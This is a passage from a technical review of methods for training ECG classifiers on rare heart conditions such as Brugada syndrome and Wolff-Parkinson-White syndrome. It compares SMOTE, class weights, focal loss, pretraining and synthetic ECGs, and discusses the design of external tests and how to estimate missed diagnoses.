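| London, SimCLR | 0.815 → 0.766 | 0.974 → 0.972 | 339 → 351 |
| Zhongshan, SimCLR | 0.709 → 0.756 | 0.979 → 0.966 | 220 → 67 |
| PTB-XL, MoCo-V2 | 0.710 → 0.752 | 0.969 → 0.960 | 171 → 218 |
| London, MoCo-V2 | 0.775 → 0.801 | 0.961 → 0.963 | 272 → 140 |
| Zhongshan, MoCo-V2 | 0.713 → 0.739 | 0.967 → 0.970 | 8 → 33 |

The counts in the paper are more reliable than the percentages printed beside them. For the basic model with SMOTE, the paper lists 71 false alarms among 200 ECGs as 22% instead of 36%, and two other percentages in that row are also wrong. The counts, however, add up to the published total of 187.

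SMOTE increased false alarms for five of the nine programs and reduced them for four, about the split expected by chance. Some of the changes were worryingly large. With SMOTE, the program with the best internal scores went from 122 false alarms to 418, while its internal specificity fell only from 0.989 to 0.983. Anyone choosing by the internal test would have picked this program with SMOTE. The version with the fewest false alarms on the look-alikes, 8 of 611, had the lowest internal accuracy of all 18 versions.

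The programs confused Brugada syndrome with right bundle branch block even though the training data included the block. In the internal test, people with the block made up a third of those without Brugada syndrome. The best program with SMOTE flagged at most about 5% of their beats, even if every false alarm came from them. At Vanderbilt, it flagged 131 of 200 ECGs with the same block, or 66%. Counting ECGs instead of beats may explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

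That program also flagged 72% of the ECGs with early repolarisation, 69% of those from heart attacks and 7 of the 11 from people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. These conditions look quite different from one another, so the similar rates suggest that the program was reacting to something the Vanderbilt recordings shared, perhaps the machines or their filters. Running it on a few hundred normal ECGs from Vanderbilt could have settled this. If it had flagged two thirds of those too, the main problem would not be that the other conditions resemble Brugada syndrome.

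In an analysis of which parts of the ECG mattered, the most influential leads for the internal Brugada ECGs were V1 and V2, where cardiologists also look for the Brugada pattern. The analysis did not reveal the risk of errors at other hospitals, because a program can use the correct leads and still misjudge what another hospital's machines record there.

The look-alike test counts false alarms but not missed diagnoses. A program that never reported Brugada syndrome would get a perfect score, with no false alarms. The program with 8 false alarms may distinguish the look-alikes well, or it may give low scores to everything from Vanderbilt and miss most Brugada patients there. Adding Brugada patients from Shanghai to the test would not help, because a program could then score well just by telling the two hospitals apart.

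### How much could be chance between training runs

A neural network usually starts training with random weights and processes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so another seed produces a somewhat different network from the same data. Saleh and colleagues appear to have reported one trained network for each row and setting. They fixed the seed for dividing the data, which lets others repeat the split but doesn't show how much the results depend on chance in training.

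Measured performance can depend heavily on the training run, especially for rare classes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained one kind of ECG network 20 times on PTB-XL, changing only the seed for the starting weights. Averaged over 12 rhythm classes, ROC-AUC varied by 4.1 percentage points. For one rhythm with 14 test cases, it ranged from 0.766 to 0.969. All 20 runs used the same test patients, so the whole range came from training.

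Classifiers that perform similarly on a normal test can perform differently on unfamiliar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They did about equally well on ordinary test images but very differently on corrupted ones. The training data didn't determine how the networks should treat corrupted images, so the results depended on the seed. A similar effect could explain part of the change from 122 to 418 false alarms, or from 362 to 45.

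Significance tests do not solve this problem, because they usually treat each trained network as fixed and estimate only how much the result would vary with other patients. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging models to show that variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to call one method better than another. A useful experiment for the Brugada study would be to train each version 10 or 20 times and compare the ranges of false alarms with and without SMOTE. If the ranges overlapped heavily, the published swings would be weak evidence about the effect of SMOTE itself.

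### Why artificial cases do not widen coverage

Even if training involved no randomness, there would be little reason to expect SMOTE to prepare a program for another hospital. SMOTE interpolates between real beats, so it cannot add a form of the disease that the training patients lack, or the effects of recording equipment that was not used on them.

An ECG machine filters the signal to remove drift and interference. Most such filters are linear, which means that averaging two signals and then filtering the result gives the same trace as filtering both and then averaging. If *F* is the filter and *a* and *b* are the unfiltered beats of two patients, then

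λ*F*(*a*) + (1 − λ)*F*(*b*) = *F*(λ*a* + (1 − λ)*b*)

SMOTE averages two recorded beats, which gives the same result as using the same machine to record an average of the two hearts. However many artificial beats a developer makes, they all look as if they came from the machine already in use. This matters for Brugada syndrome because a filter that removes slow drift can also change the shape of the ST segment. If the training cases come from two kinds of machine, SMOTE can also produce beats partway between the two, but it still cannot produce beats like those from a third kind.

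Electrode placement has a similar effect. Doctors who suspect Brugada syndrome often place the chest electrodes higher than usual, which can reveal a pattern that the standard position misses. Interpolating between recordings from the standard position cannot reproduce that pattern. Similarly, interpolating between the ECGs of two middle-aged adults from Shanghai cannot produce the ECG of a child, or a variant found only in families elsewhere.

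SMOTE also adds no examples of look-alike conditions, because these belong to the majority class, which it leaves unchanged. The people without Brugada syndrome in the Zhongshan training set had either normal ECGs or right bundle branch block, so nearly every clearly raised ST segment used to train the basic model must have come from a Brugada patient. Adding 1,178 artificial Brugada beats strengthened the association between raised ST segments and Brugada syndrome. Real ECGs from people with early repolarisation or heart attacks, labelled "not Brugada", would have weakened it.

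Saleh and colleagues checked the variety of their artificial beats with t-SNE, a method that plots similar items close together on a flat chart. The artificial beats clustered with the real ones, which they took as a sign that the beats were plausible but added little diversity. They also tried generating beats with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce new examples, but rejected these beats after expert review because the twelve leads were inconsistent with one another.

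### Resampled models tested on other databases

A much broader study than those of look-alike ECGs, published in 2024 and summarised by Intharah and colleagues, tested whether resampling helps 1,566 clinical prediction models transfer to other data. The researchers used three American insurance databases and one German database of health records. The models predicted which people starting drug treatment for depression would develop various conditions within a year.

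The researchers studied 58 combinations of database and condition, with a median of 84 people who did not develop the condition for each person who did. For each combination, they trained a form of logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting on the original data and on eight resampled versions, each made by either copying minority cases or removing majority ones until the ratio was at most 20, 10, 2 or 1 to 1. They then tested each model on held-out patients from its own database and on patients from the others, leaving out any test with fewer than 100 cases.

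Resampling generally did not raise ROC-AUC, whether models were tested at the original hospital or at others. ROC-AUC changed little for logistic regression and gradient boosting. Random forests trained on copied cases often did substantially worse, and the results varied more when there were few cases. Picking the resampling method that had done best in cross-validation did not help on the test patients either. Resampling also inflated the predicted risks, though recalibration mostly corrected that.

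This study is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but it did not include SMOTE. SMOTE works by interpolating between numbers, and nearly all of the study's measurements were yes-or-no entries, such as whether a patient had a given diagnosis. The study also provides no direct evidence about ECGs.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment and validation of a machine learning-based predictive model for in-hospital mortality*, predicted deaths among heart attack patients with diabetes. They trained their model on 678 patients from a Boston hospital and tested it on 477 from a hospital in Nanchong, China, 91 of whom died. SMOTE had raised sensitivity in the internal test, but in Nanchong sensitivity was 0.791 without SMOTE and 0.769 with it, so the model identified 70 of the 91 deaths instead of 72. ROC-AUC barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.845.

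A difference of two patients could easily be chance, so SMOTE had no clear effect in China. One likely reason is that Zeng and colleagues set the threshold at the highest Youden's J in training, instead of leaving it at 50%. That threshold gives a model reasonable sensitivity even without SMOTE. They also chose their algorithm by its ROC-AUC on the Chinese patients, so its external score is somewhat inflated.

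Outside cardiology, SMOTE did find more patients in one external test. *Preoperative differentiation of spinal tuberculosis, pyogenic, and brucellar spondylitis* compares it with class weights for telling the three spinal infections apart in 395 external patients. With SMOTE, sensitivity for the rarest infection, brucellar spondylitis, rose from 63.1% to 70.8%, while specificity fell from 94.8% to 92.1%. The published rates fit a group of 65 patients with this infection, which means SMOTE found five more of them and raised about nine more false alarms. Average ROC-AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.846, so this looks like another shift in the operating point. The reported rise in F1 from 0.667 to 0.712 is doubtful, since the counts give only 0.672 after SMOTE.

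### Designing an external test

An external test of a classifier for a rare condition needs three groups of people, preferably tested at the same hospitals on the same machines. The numbers below are for a Brugada classifier. The margins are approximate 95% intervals, assuming a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 99%.

| Group | What it measures | Number | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
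| Confirmed Brugada patients | Sensitivity | 100 to 200 | ±8 to ±5.5 points |
| Consecutive patients having an ECG | False alarms in ordinary use | 10,000 | ±0.2 points |
| People with each look-alike condition | False alarms for that condition | 200 each | ±7 points at most |

The number of cases is the hardest requirement to meet. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 people with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, prefers to calculate the number from the precision needed for the particular model and setting. A series of consecutive patients will include too few cases of such a rare condition, so developers will usually have to collect cases from several specialist centres. Doctors have already diagnosed these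 patients, whose ECGs may be more typical than those of undiagnosed people, so the measured sensitivity may be too high.

Measured performance can depend more on which people without the condition are included than on which hospital the data come from. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) reports testing a program for detecting heart muscle disease, unchanged, on six outside datasets. In the two that compared selected patients with selected controls, ROC-AUC was 0.974 and 0.958. In the other four, it was between 0.808 and 0.836, close to the 0.800 at the hospital that built the program. At a threshold fixed in advance, the positive predictive value in the low-prevalence datasets was between 1.6% and 11%.

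*Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* (Jamileh, Elmewafy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for cardiac amyloidosis. An ECG program at the Mayo Clinic had a ROC-AUC of 0.91 with matched controls. In later patients at the clinic, using an earlier threshold, its ROC-AUC was 0.84 and its sensitivity was 64.3%, so it missed about 157 of 440 patients with the disease. Another test used patients referred for an amyloidosis scan. Those without the disease probably resembled those with it, and an existing ECG program reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.79, with a specificity of 64%.

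Testing on look-alike groups is therefore worthwhile, but few developers do it. Athletes are an obvious look-alike group for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy because training can enlarge a healthy heart. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy in Athletes* reviewed 58 full reports and excluded 56, many because they gave no separate results for athletes.

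Before the test, the developer should freeze the network, the signal processing and the threshold. *Artificial intelligence-enabled single-lead ECG for non-invasive hyperkalemia detection* (2026) follows this approach for a program that detects high blood potassium. ROC-AUC fell from 0.936 in the internal test to 0.858 in later patients at the same hospital and 0.808 at another hospital. More than 99.3% of the people the program cleared at the other hospital were free of the condition, but a high figure is easy to reach when a condition is rare. If 0.7% of people had the condition, a program that cleared everyone would be right about 99.3% of them.

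Retraining even the last layer on the new hospital's data means the test no longer shows how the original program performs there. Huang and colleagues retrained theirs this way for PTB-XL, but they also tested it without adjustment on 1,385 ECGs with rare diagnoses from Renji Hospital, where it had a sensitivity of 84.2% and a specificity of 86.6%. Unlike the Brugada look-alike test, this one included real cases, so it could measure missed diagnoses.

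Because the Brugada pattern comes and goes, the correct diagnosis has to come from something other than the ECG given to the program. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* lists ways to find a hidden pattern, including longer monitoring, ECGs recorded during a fever and drug tests. The developer should report two sensitivities, one for recordings in which experts can see the pattern and one for all patients with the syndrome, including those whose recording looked normal. If the first is low, the program is at fault. If only the second is low, a better program may not help much, but repeating the ECG or placing the electrodes higher might.

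To judge SMOTE in such a test, the developer should train the program with and without it, using at least ten seeds each. Results at the frozen thresholds show how each version would perform if a hospital installed it unchanged. The developer should also set both versions to flag the same number of the 10,000 consecutive patients and count the Brugada patients each one finds. With 200 Brugada patients, a gain of 2.7 points, as in the internal test in Shanghai, would mean finding five or six more of them, a difference that variation between seeds could easily hide.

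## Other ways to train for a rare condition

SMOTE only recombines the cases a developer already has. Other remedies add new information, such as more patients, ECGs of other conditions or medical knowledge of the disease, or change how much each existing case counts in training.

### More real cases: the Wolff-Parkinson-White study

The most direct remedy is to find more patients, and Altman's August 2026 WPW study measured how much that helps. Altman pooled two archives because each had only about 70 cases, too few to choose reliably between detectors. In the pooled data, a detector could score better by recognising the hospital, because WPW is twice as common in the German archive. The hospitals used different machines and filters, and a program trained only on recordings without WPW could tell which archive a recording came from with a ROC-AUC of 0.949. Altman therefore kept a measurement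 only if it separated WPW from other recordings in the same direction in both archives.

The study compared seven descriptions of the same recordings. The table gives the average precision of each detector in cross-validation. Random guessing would score about 0.0021.

| What the detector uses | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Shape of the start of the QRS complex | 0.198 |
| Statistics of the whole ten seconds | 0.299 |
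| Direction of the heart's electrical activity in three dimensions | 0.429 |
| Measurements from the ECG machine (German archive only) | 0.583 |
| Short-lived frequency patterns at the start of the QRS complex (wavelets) | 0.619 |
| Raw signal, through a small neural network | 0.651 |
| Shape of a typical beat | 0.718 |

All of these did far better than the textbook criteria, a short PR interval and a wide QRS complex. A rule based on those criteria found 53 of the 142 cases and flagged 17,751 other recordings, partly because a delta wave makes it hard for the measuring software to locate where the QRS complex begins.

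Altman's final system averages the percentile ranks from the typical-beat and wavelet detectors. On the held-out recordings, it had an average precision of 0.595 (95% confidence interval 0.346 to 0.854) and found 8 of the 14 cases, with 3 false alarms among 6,699 other recordings. The typical-beat detector alone also found 8 cases, but with 10 false alarms.

Altman took unusually thorough precautions against leakage. Altman divided the recordings into ten folds, kept all recordings from each known patient in the same fold, and used the last fold only once, after finalizing every choice. The Chinese archive has no patient identifiers, so Altman compared all pairs of the 142 WPW recordings and found no near-duplicates. Altman also shuffled the labels and retrained the five detectors built from the signal measurements. Their average precision fell to 0.002 or 0.003, as expected if nothing had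 leaked.

The scores in the table are probably still too high, because Altman chose the measurements once, using all eight development folds, so each fold had a small influence on the detector it later tested. When Altman instead repeated the choice within each round of cross-validation for two larger models that drew on every detector's measurements, their average precision fell from 0.727 to 0.613 and from 0.740 to 0.610. The bias in the table's scores is probably smaller, since Altman had fewer measurements to choose from for each of those detectors.

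Altman then tried to improve the system without adding cases. Including the three-dimensional detector in the vote lowered average precision by 0.049. Combining all the measurements in one model raised it by 0.009, or by 0.023 with the textbook intervals added, but neither gain was distinguishable from chance. The neural network was not clearly better than the wavelet detector, and pretraining it on the unlabelled development recordings made almost no difference (0.625 with pretraining, 0.628 without). Adding cases did help. The typical-beat detector improved from 0.317 with 12 WPW recordings to 0.715 with all 115, and was still improving as the last ones were added. The wavelet detector did not measurably improve with the last dozen recordings.

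These results are a good reason to collect more WPW recordings, but they don't show that a better network would fail. Altman worked on a laptop, with a network about a hundredth the usual size in ECG research, and did not try one that others had pretrained on a large collection.

Altman also ran the finished system on 10,344 ECGs from a third archive, in Georgia in the United States, and sorted them into five levels of suspicion. Only nine reached the top two levels, none of them labelled WPW. Of the 1,648 recordings with conduction faults that can resemble WPW, only two reached those levels. The archive has just two recordings labelled WPW. The system put one at the middle level and the other at the lowest, along with 89% of all the recordings. At the threshold used in the held-out test, it would have flagged neither. The recording at the lowest level has a narrow QRS complex and no obvious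 delta wave, so its label may be wrong, but no cardiologist checked it and Altman counts it as a miss. The test gives useful evidence about false alarms but very little about sensitivity, because one success in two is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

A detector can also help find the cases needed to train a better one. Altman describes a Chinese screening programme with 3.57 million single-lead recordings, in which cardiologists confirmed only 55 cases of WPW. Using a program to select recordings for review cut the number they read per confirmed case from about 1,104 to 18. But a program mostly finds cases like those it already detects. The program used in China had a sensitivity of 48% for people with WPW alone and 20% for those who also had another heart condition. A hospital that collects cases this way should add some from a source that doesn't depend on the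 program, such as records of patients treated by catheter.

### Making each case count for more

Class weights leave the data alone and multiply the penalty for errors on the rare class. If *p* is the probability that the program gives to the condition, the penalties are:

recording with the condition: −*w* × log(*p*)

any other recording: −log(1 − *p*)

The usual weight *w* is the number of other recordings divided by the number of cases. In Altman's development data this was 53,425 / 115, or 464.6.

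To see what the weight does, take a group of recordings that look alike, of which a share *q* have the condition. The average penalty for the group is lowest when

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *w* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

The weight therefore multiplies the odds by *w*, just as *w* copies of each case would, and an ideal program would rank patients as before. In practice, weighting can slightly improve or worsen performance. It slightly raised macro F1 on all four heartbeat databases that Li and colleagues tested. In a 2025 study described by Intharah and colleagues, a new oversampling method did no better than class weights, plain copying or no correction. That study was the only one in their collection with a protocol registered in advance. Altman reports no detectors trained without weights, so the WPW study cannot show whether weighting helped. A large weight also magnifies labelling errors, since one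 recording wrongly labelled WPW would count as much as 465 others.

Focal loss gives extra weight to recordings that the program currently gets wrong, whichever class they belong to. If *r* is the probability given to the right answer, the penalty is:

−(1 − *r*)^γ × log(*r*)

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary penalty. With γ = 2, a common choice, the penalty shrinks a hundredfold for a recording whose right answer has a probability of 0.9, but by only 19% if that probability is 0.1. Suppose a half-trained program gives every recording in Altman's pooled archive a 10% probability of WPW. Raising γ from 0 to 2 then increases the 142 WPW cases' share of the total penalty from about 4% to 79%, so training concentrates on them without any explicit class weight.

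Focal loss also gives extra weight to recordings with wrong labels, which look like hard examples. This matters for WPW, because five of the 25 false alarms in Altman's cross-validation were recordings that the Chinese archive codes as early activation of the ventricles. Focal loss would push a network to call such recordings normal. The network's scores would also need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. The best evidence on heart data comes from the alarm study by Khanolkar and colleagues, in which focal loss and a heavier penalty for missed alarms ranked patients almost equally well.

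Logit adjustment builds the rarity of each class into training. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts these scores into probabilities. During training, the developer adds a correction:

adjusted score = raw score + *s* × log(share of the class in the training data)

With *s* = 1 and a condition in 0.2% of recordings, the correction lowers the log-odds of the condition by 6.2, so the network has to produce raw scores that are 6.2 higher to compensate. After training, the developer drops the correction and uses the raw scores, which treat the classes as equally common. A developer can also train as usual and subtract the same term afterwards. For a single condition, this is equivalent to lowering the threshold. It is more useful when a program chooses among many diagnoses, because it adjusts all of them at once without retraining.

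Dai and colleagues let the network learn a separate *s*, between 0.5 and 3, for the presence and the absence of each rhythm. They combined this with altered copies of rare recordings and a method that groups similar ECGs. In PTB-XL, their system had a sensitivity of 0.920 for a group of fast rhythms found in 0.20% of recordings, compared with 0.600 for the best of the rival methods they single out. Its sensitivity was only 0.320 for a group of rhythms in which extra beats recur in a regular pattern (0.27% of recordings).

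These figures rest on very few patients. They are all multiples of 0.04, as they would be with five test recordings and five training runs, so 0.920 probably means an average of 4.6 recordings out of five. They also depend heavily on the settings. When Dai and colleagues varied one setting that controls how sharply the method separates similar ECGs, sensitivity ranged from 0.36 to 1.00 for the fast rhythms but barely changed for common rhythms. Learning *s* had no clear benefit. With *s* fixed at 1, average precision over the six categories was slightly higher (0.499 instead of 0.495), and average sensitivity fell from 0.709 to 0.661, which was less than the variation between runs.

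Other methods train a network in two stages, first to extract features from an ECG and then to classify it. Intharah and colleagues summarise work on images in which researchers trained a network on the natural class mix and then retrained only its last layer on balanced data, which worked better than balancing from the start. Intharah and colleagues also cite a comparison in which popular remedies for class imbalance conflicted and lowered accuracy when combined badly, which is a good reason to test them one at a time.

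### Learning from other ECGs first

A hospital with 50 cases of a rare condition may have a million other ECGs. A network pretrained on these learns what heartbeats look like, so it only has to learn from the 50 cases what is different about the condition. In the Brugada study by Saleh and colleagues, pretraining on a common conduction fault helped more than SMOTE in the internal test.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on ECG-LT, treating the 43 diagnoses with fewer than 400 examples as rare. They hid parts of each ECG and trained a network to restore them, using both the whole ten seconds and single heartbeats. The network estimated its uncertainty at each point, and the penalty divided the squared error by that uncertainty, so errors in naturally variable stretches counted for less. It also predicted the patient's age and sex and measurements such as the PR interval. None of this training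 requires a diagnosis. A network that has learnt to restore normal ECGs restores abnormal ones badly, so the size of the error measures abnormality.

They then trained a classifier on what the network had learnt, using a variant of focal loss that ignores absent diagnoses the classifier already rates as very unlikely. They trained on recordings from 2020 or earlier and tested on those from 2021. Splitting by date does not by itself prevent the same patient from appearing in both sets.

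| Pretraining | ROC-AUC, common diagnoses | ROC-AUC, rare diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.940 | 0.858 |
| Contrastive learning (matching altered versions of the same ECG) | 0.937 | 0.886 |
| MoCo (a form of contrastive learning) | 0.964 | 0.808 |
| An earlier anomaly-detection method | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Restoring hidden parts, network then frozen | 0.962 | 0.914 |
| Restoring hidden parts, trained together with the classifier | 0.969 | 0.947 |

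The pretraining method MoCo was among the best methods for common diagnoses and the worst for rare ones, where it reduced performance. A developer who chose a pretrained network by its average score could easily pick one that does poorly on rare conditions.

The frozen network mainly improved specificity on the rare diagnoses, from 0.762 to 0.912, while sensitivity stayed at about 0.88. Joint training raised sensitivity to 0.922 and specificity to 0.925. But the rare test set has only 386 ECGs, about nine per diagnosis, and the published counts imply that none of them are normal. Specificity here therefore seems to measure how well the model told rare conditions from one another, not how many healthy people it would flag. On the unusual ECGs from Renji Hospital, ROC-AUC was 0.773 without pretraining, 0.790 with the frozen network and 0.854 with joint training, so only joint training kept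 a substantial advantage over no pretraining at another hospital.

Ayyub, Haider and colleagues (2026) also found, in *TransECG-SSL*, that restoring hidden parts worked better than contrastive learning. They pretrained networks on heartbeats without labels, froze them and fitted a simple classifier on top, keeping training and test patients separate. In all seven combinations of databases, pretraining with a mixture of the two methods gave a higher balanced accuracy than pretraining with labels, for example 0.646 against 0.567 on one database of supraventricular beats. Contrastive learning alone was far worse, at 0.20 to 0.35. The rarest classes remained difficult. On the INCART database, the mixed method had an accuracy of 84.5% but a balanced accuracy of only 0.383, where guessing would give 0.2. One of the five classes had four training beats and two test beats, so those two test beats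 determined a fifth of the balanced accuracy.

Altman's attempt at pretraining may have failed because it used 53,540 recordings and a tiny network, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on about 900,000 recordings. Few hospitals have that many, but a hospital can start from an ECG foundation model, a large network already pretrained for general use. Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-ECG-FM*, trained one by matching 720,102 ECGs to reports on the same patients, including heart ultrasound, chest X-ray and discharge reports. Its ROC-AUC averaged 0.936 over 98 diagnostic labels at other hospitals. The strongest earlier model, trained on more than ten million ECGs, reached 0.915. A network with random weights reached 0.836, so a large part of the score requires no pretraining.

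An average over 98 labels is weak evidence about any one rare diagnosis. A test with fewer training labels is more relevant. When Lewis and colleagues used only 1% of the training labels, the new model's ROC-AUC for the PTB-XL labels that describe wave shapes fell from 0.897 to 0.667. Pretraining reduced the need for labelled cases but did not remove it. Published results on PTB-XL can also rest on very few test cases, even for WPW, where Altman traced an often-cited ROC-AUC of 0.855 to a test set with eight cases.

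Foundation models also exist for tables of measurements. Intharah and colleagues tested one, TabPFN, on 38 standard datasets. Without resampling, its ROC-AUC was 0.014 to 0.028 higher than that of random forests and gradient boosting. SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032. A developer with a few dozen ECG measurements per patient could try such a model in an afternoon, though none of this evidence is specific to ECGs.

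### Generating ECGs

Nonaka and Seita (2026), in *Boosting ECG Classification Performance by Pre-training with Synthesized Data*, generated synthetic ECGs with a formula based on medical knowledge of each condition. Their program draws each heartbeat as the sum of five bell-shaped curves, one for each of the P, Q, R, S and T waves, and varies their height, width and timing at random. For WPW, it shortens the PR interval, adds a delta wave and widens the QRS complex. Unlike SMOTE, it can produce a PR interval shorter than any in the training data.

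Researchers pretrained ten kinds of network on 5,000 artificial ECGs of each of four abnormalities and 5,000 normal ones, then trained them on real recordings from PTB-XL, including 44 with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome (WPW). They compared these networks with the same ones trained only on real recordings, using class weights in both cases. Pretraining raised the average F1 for three of the four abnormalities, including WPW, but not for atrial fibrillation. The gains were larger when there were fewer real cases. But artificial ECGs could not replace real ones. For atrial flutter, the best network trained only on artificial data had an F1 of 0.125, compared with 0.903 for the best one trained on real data.

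This is encouraging for rare conditions with a well-understood ECG pattern, but the test was easy because the networks only had to tell each abnormality from normal ECGs, not from similar-looking abnormalities. The WPW test was also small, with 15 cases. Nonaka and Seita split the data at random by recording, so some patients may have been in both the training and test sets. They also kept the threshold at 0.5, so part of the gain in F1 could come from a change in operating point.

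Learned generators work out the pattern from data instead. There are three main kinds:

- A variational autoencoder compresses each ECG into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the ECG from it. Feeding it random lists produces new ECGs, which tend to be too smooth.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One produces ECGs and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The first may settle on a few convincing examples and repeat them with little variety.
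- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the developer has added to real ECGs in many small steps. Starting from pure noise and removing it step by step produces a new ECG.

A generator trained on 44 patients with the disease has no information about it beyond those patients' ECGs. It may still help because it can also train on common ECGs, learn how heart rate, age and noise change a tracing, and apply those changes to the rare pattern. It may equally apply them wrongly, and the classifier then learns patterns that the disease doesn't produce.

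Checking generated ECGs should therefore involve more than looking at them. In any real recording, the voltage in lead II equals the sum of those in leads I and III at every instant, apart from rounding. Software can test for this and catch some errors like those in the beats that Saleh and colleagues rejected, whose leads did not fit together. Developers can also compare the spread of intervals in the generated ECGs with that in real patients, search for near-copies of training patients' ECGs, and ask cardiologists to diagnose a mixture of real and generated tracings without knowing which are which.

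Even realistic synthetic ECGs may not help a classifier. In *High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (2025), a classifier trained only on diffusion-generated ECGs had a ROC-AUC of 0.640. Adding one eighth of the real training data raised this to 0.902, and adding all of it raised it to 0.928. Adding generated ECGs to the full set of real recordings produced marginal gains that soon levelled off.

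Generated ECGs seem more useful when real ones are scarce, but the evidence is poor. *SE-Diff* (2025) made one class artificially rare and compared several generators against no correction. All of them improved a classifier of patients' sex, and the best raised its ROC-AUC from 0.46 to 0.58. The uncorrected classifier was slightly worse than guessing, so almost any change would have helped. The paper reports larger relative gains for supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers. However, if a generator learnt from recordings withheld from the classifier, the result doesn't carry over to a disease for which no further recordings exist.

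Comparisons on other kinds of data are no more favourable to learned generators. Sakho and colleagues tested ten strategies, including GANs and diffusion models, and found that leaving the data unbalanced was competitive on most datasets. Intharah and colleagues identified 561 papers that propose a learned generator for imbalanced data, 418 of them since 2023. They found no comparison that tested such generators against both SMOTE and no resampling, used many datasets and strong classifiers, and checked the predicted probabilities.

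### What to try first

The table lists the remedies roughly in order of how much evidence supports them and how little work they take. The exception is collecting cases, which is slow and should start at once. Each comparison uses the same real patients, with thresholds set so that both programs flag the same number of people.

| Order | Remedy | Result that would justify keeping it |
|---|---|---|
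| 1 | A strong learner on the original data, with a tuned threshold | None needed, as this is the baseline |
| 2 | More real cases | Performance still rises when the last tenth of the cases is added |
| 3 | Class weights, logit adjustment or focal loss | More patients found than by the baseline |
| 4 | A pretrained network, first frozen and then trained further | More patients with this particular condition found in most of ten training runs, and again at another hospital |
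| 5 | Artificial ECGs, from formulas, learned generators or SMOTE | More patients found than with class weights and pretraining, using ECGs that passed the checks |

A simple count can show whether chance could explain why a new program finds more patients than the old one. The developer lists the patients whom only the new program finds and those whom only the old one finds, and ignores the rest. If the programs were equally good, each listed patient would be equally likely to be on either list. A result at least as lopsided as six gained and none lost, in either direction, would then happen by chance about 3% of the time. For eight gained and two lost, the figure is about 11%, which is too high to justify a more complicated program. If a remedy changes the result for fewer than six patients, this test cannot distinguish its effect from chance at the usual 5% level, and the developer should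 keep the simpler program until there are more patients to test.

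## Estimating missed diagnoses before clinical use

A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know how many patients with the condition the classifier would miss among the people tested there. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on a sensitivity that was often measured on very few real cases and on ECGs unlike the hospital's own.

### Brugada syndrome in 100,000 ECGs

Suppose a hospital runs Saleh and colleagues' basic Brugada model on ECGs from 100,000 people, 1 in 5,000 of whom has the syndrome. The table applies the error rates from the internal test to the 20 people with the syndrome and the 99,980 without it.

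| | Without SMOTE | With SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.762 | 0.789 |
| Specificity | 0.979 | 0.968 |
| Patients found, of 20 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Patients missed | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| False alarms | 2,100 | 3,200 |
| False alarms per patient found | 138 | 203 |

With SMOTE, the model would find one more patient in about every 185,000 ECGs, at the cost of roughly 2,000 more false alarms.

If the hospital can follow up only 1,000 people and picks them at random from those flagged, as Fraiman and Fraiman assume, SMOTE could increase the number of missed diagnoses. The hospital would reach 47% of the people flagged without SMOTE and find about 7 patients. With SMOTE, it would reach 31% and find about 5. If it instead followed up the people with the highest scores first, it would probably find about the same number of patients with or without SMOTE.

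All of these figures could be far off because they come from an enriched test set and appear to describe heartbeats rather than people. Even if they hold for people, the specificity is based on about 8 false alarms among 396 people, which is compatible with 900 to 3,900 false alarms per 100,000. Look-alike conditions could raise the number of false alarms further. The model flagged 48 of the 200 Vanderbilt ECGs with early repolarisation. If 5,000 of the 100,000 people had early repolarisation, that rate would mean 1,200 false alarms from this group, compared with about 105 at the internal rate.

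The estimate of missed patients is probably too low, because some people with the syndrome would have a normal tracing on the day of screening. If only half of the 20 patients showed the pattern that day, the model without SMOTE would find 7 or 8 of them and miss about 12.

### What a few real cases can prove

Suppose a program detects 9 of 10 test patients who have the condition, so its measured sensitivity is 90%. A program with a true sensitivity of 56% would do at least this well about 2.7% of the time. A 95% confidence interval usually excludes a lower sensitivity only if it would produce a result at least this good less than 2.5% of the time, so the interval narrowly includes 56%.

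A perfect result can mislead too. If a program misses a share *m* of all patients, the chance that it finds *n* test patients in a row is

(1 − *m*)^*n*

If a program misses 10% of patients with the condition, it has about a 4% chance of missing none in a test of 30 such patients. A program with no misses in that test could therefore still miss nearly one patient in ten. When there are no misses, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients tested who have the condition. To show that a program misses fewer than 1% of these patients, a developer would need to test it on about 300 of them with no misses.

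The table converts several test results into numbers of missed diagnoses among the 20 Brugada patients in 100,000 people. It uses exact two-sided intervals, which are slightly wider than the rule of three gives.

| Real patients found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Patients missed per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 56% to 99.7% | 0.1 to 8.9 |
| 30 of 30 | 88% to 100% | 0 to 2.3 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 2.5 to 5.8 |
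| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% | 2.9 to 5.2 |

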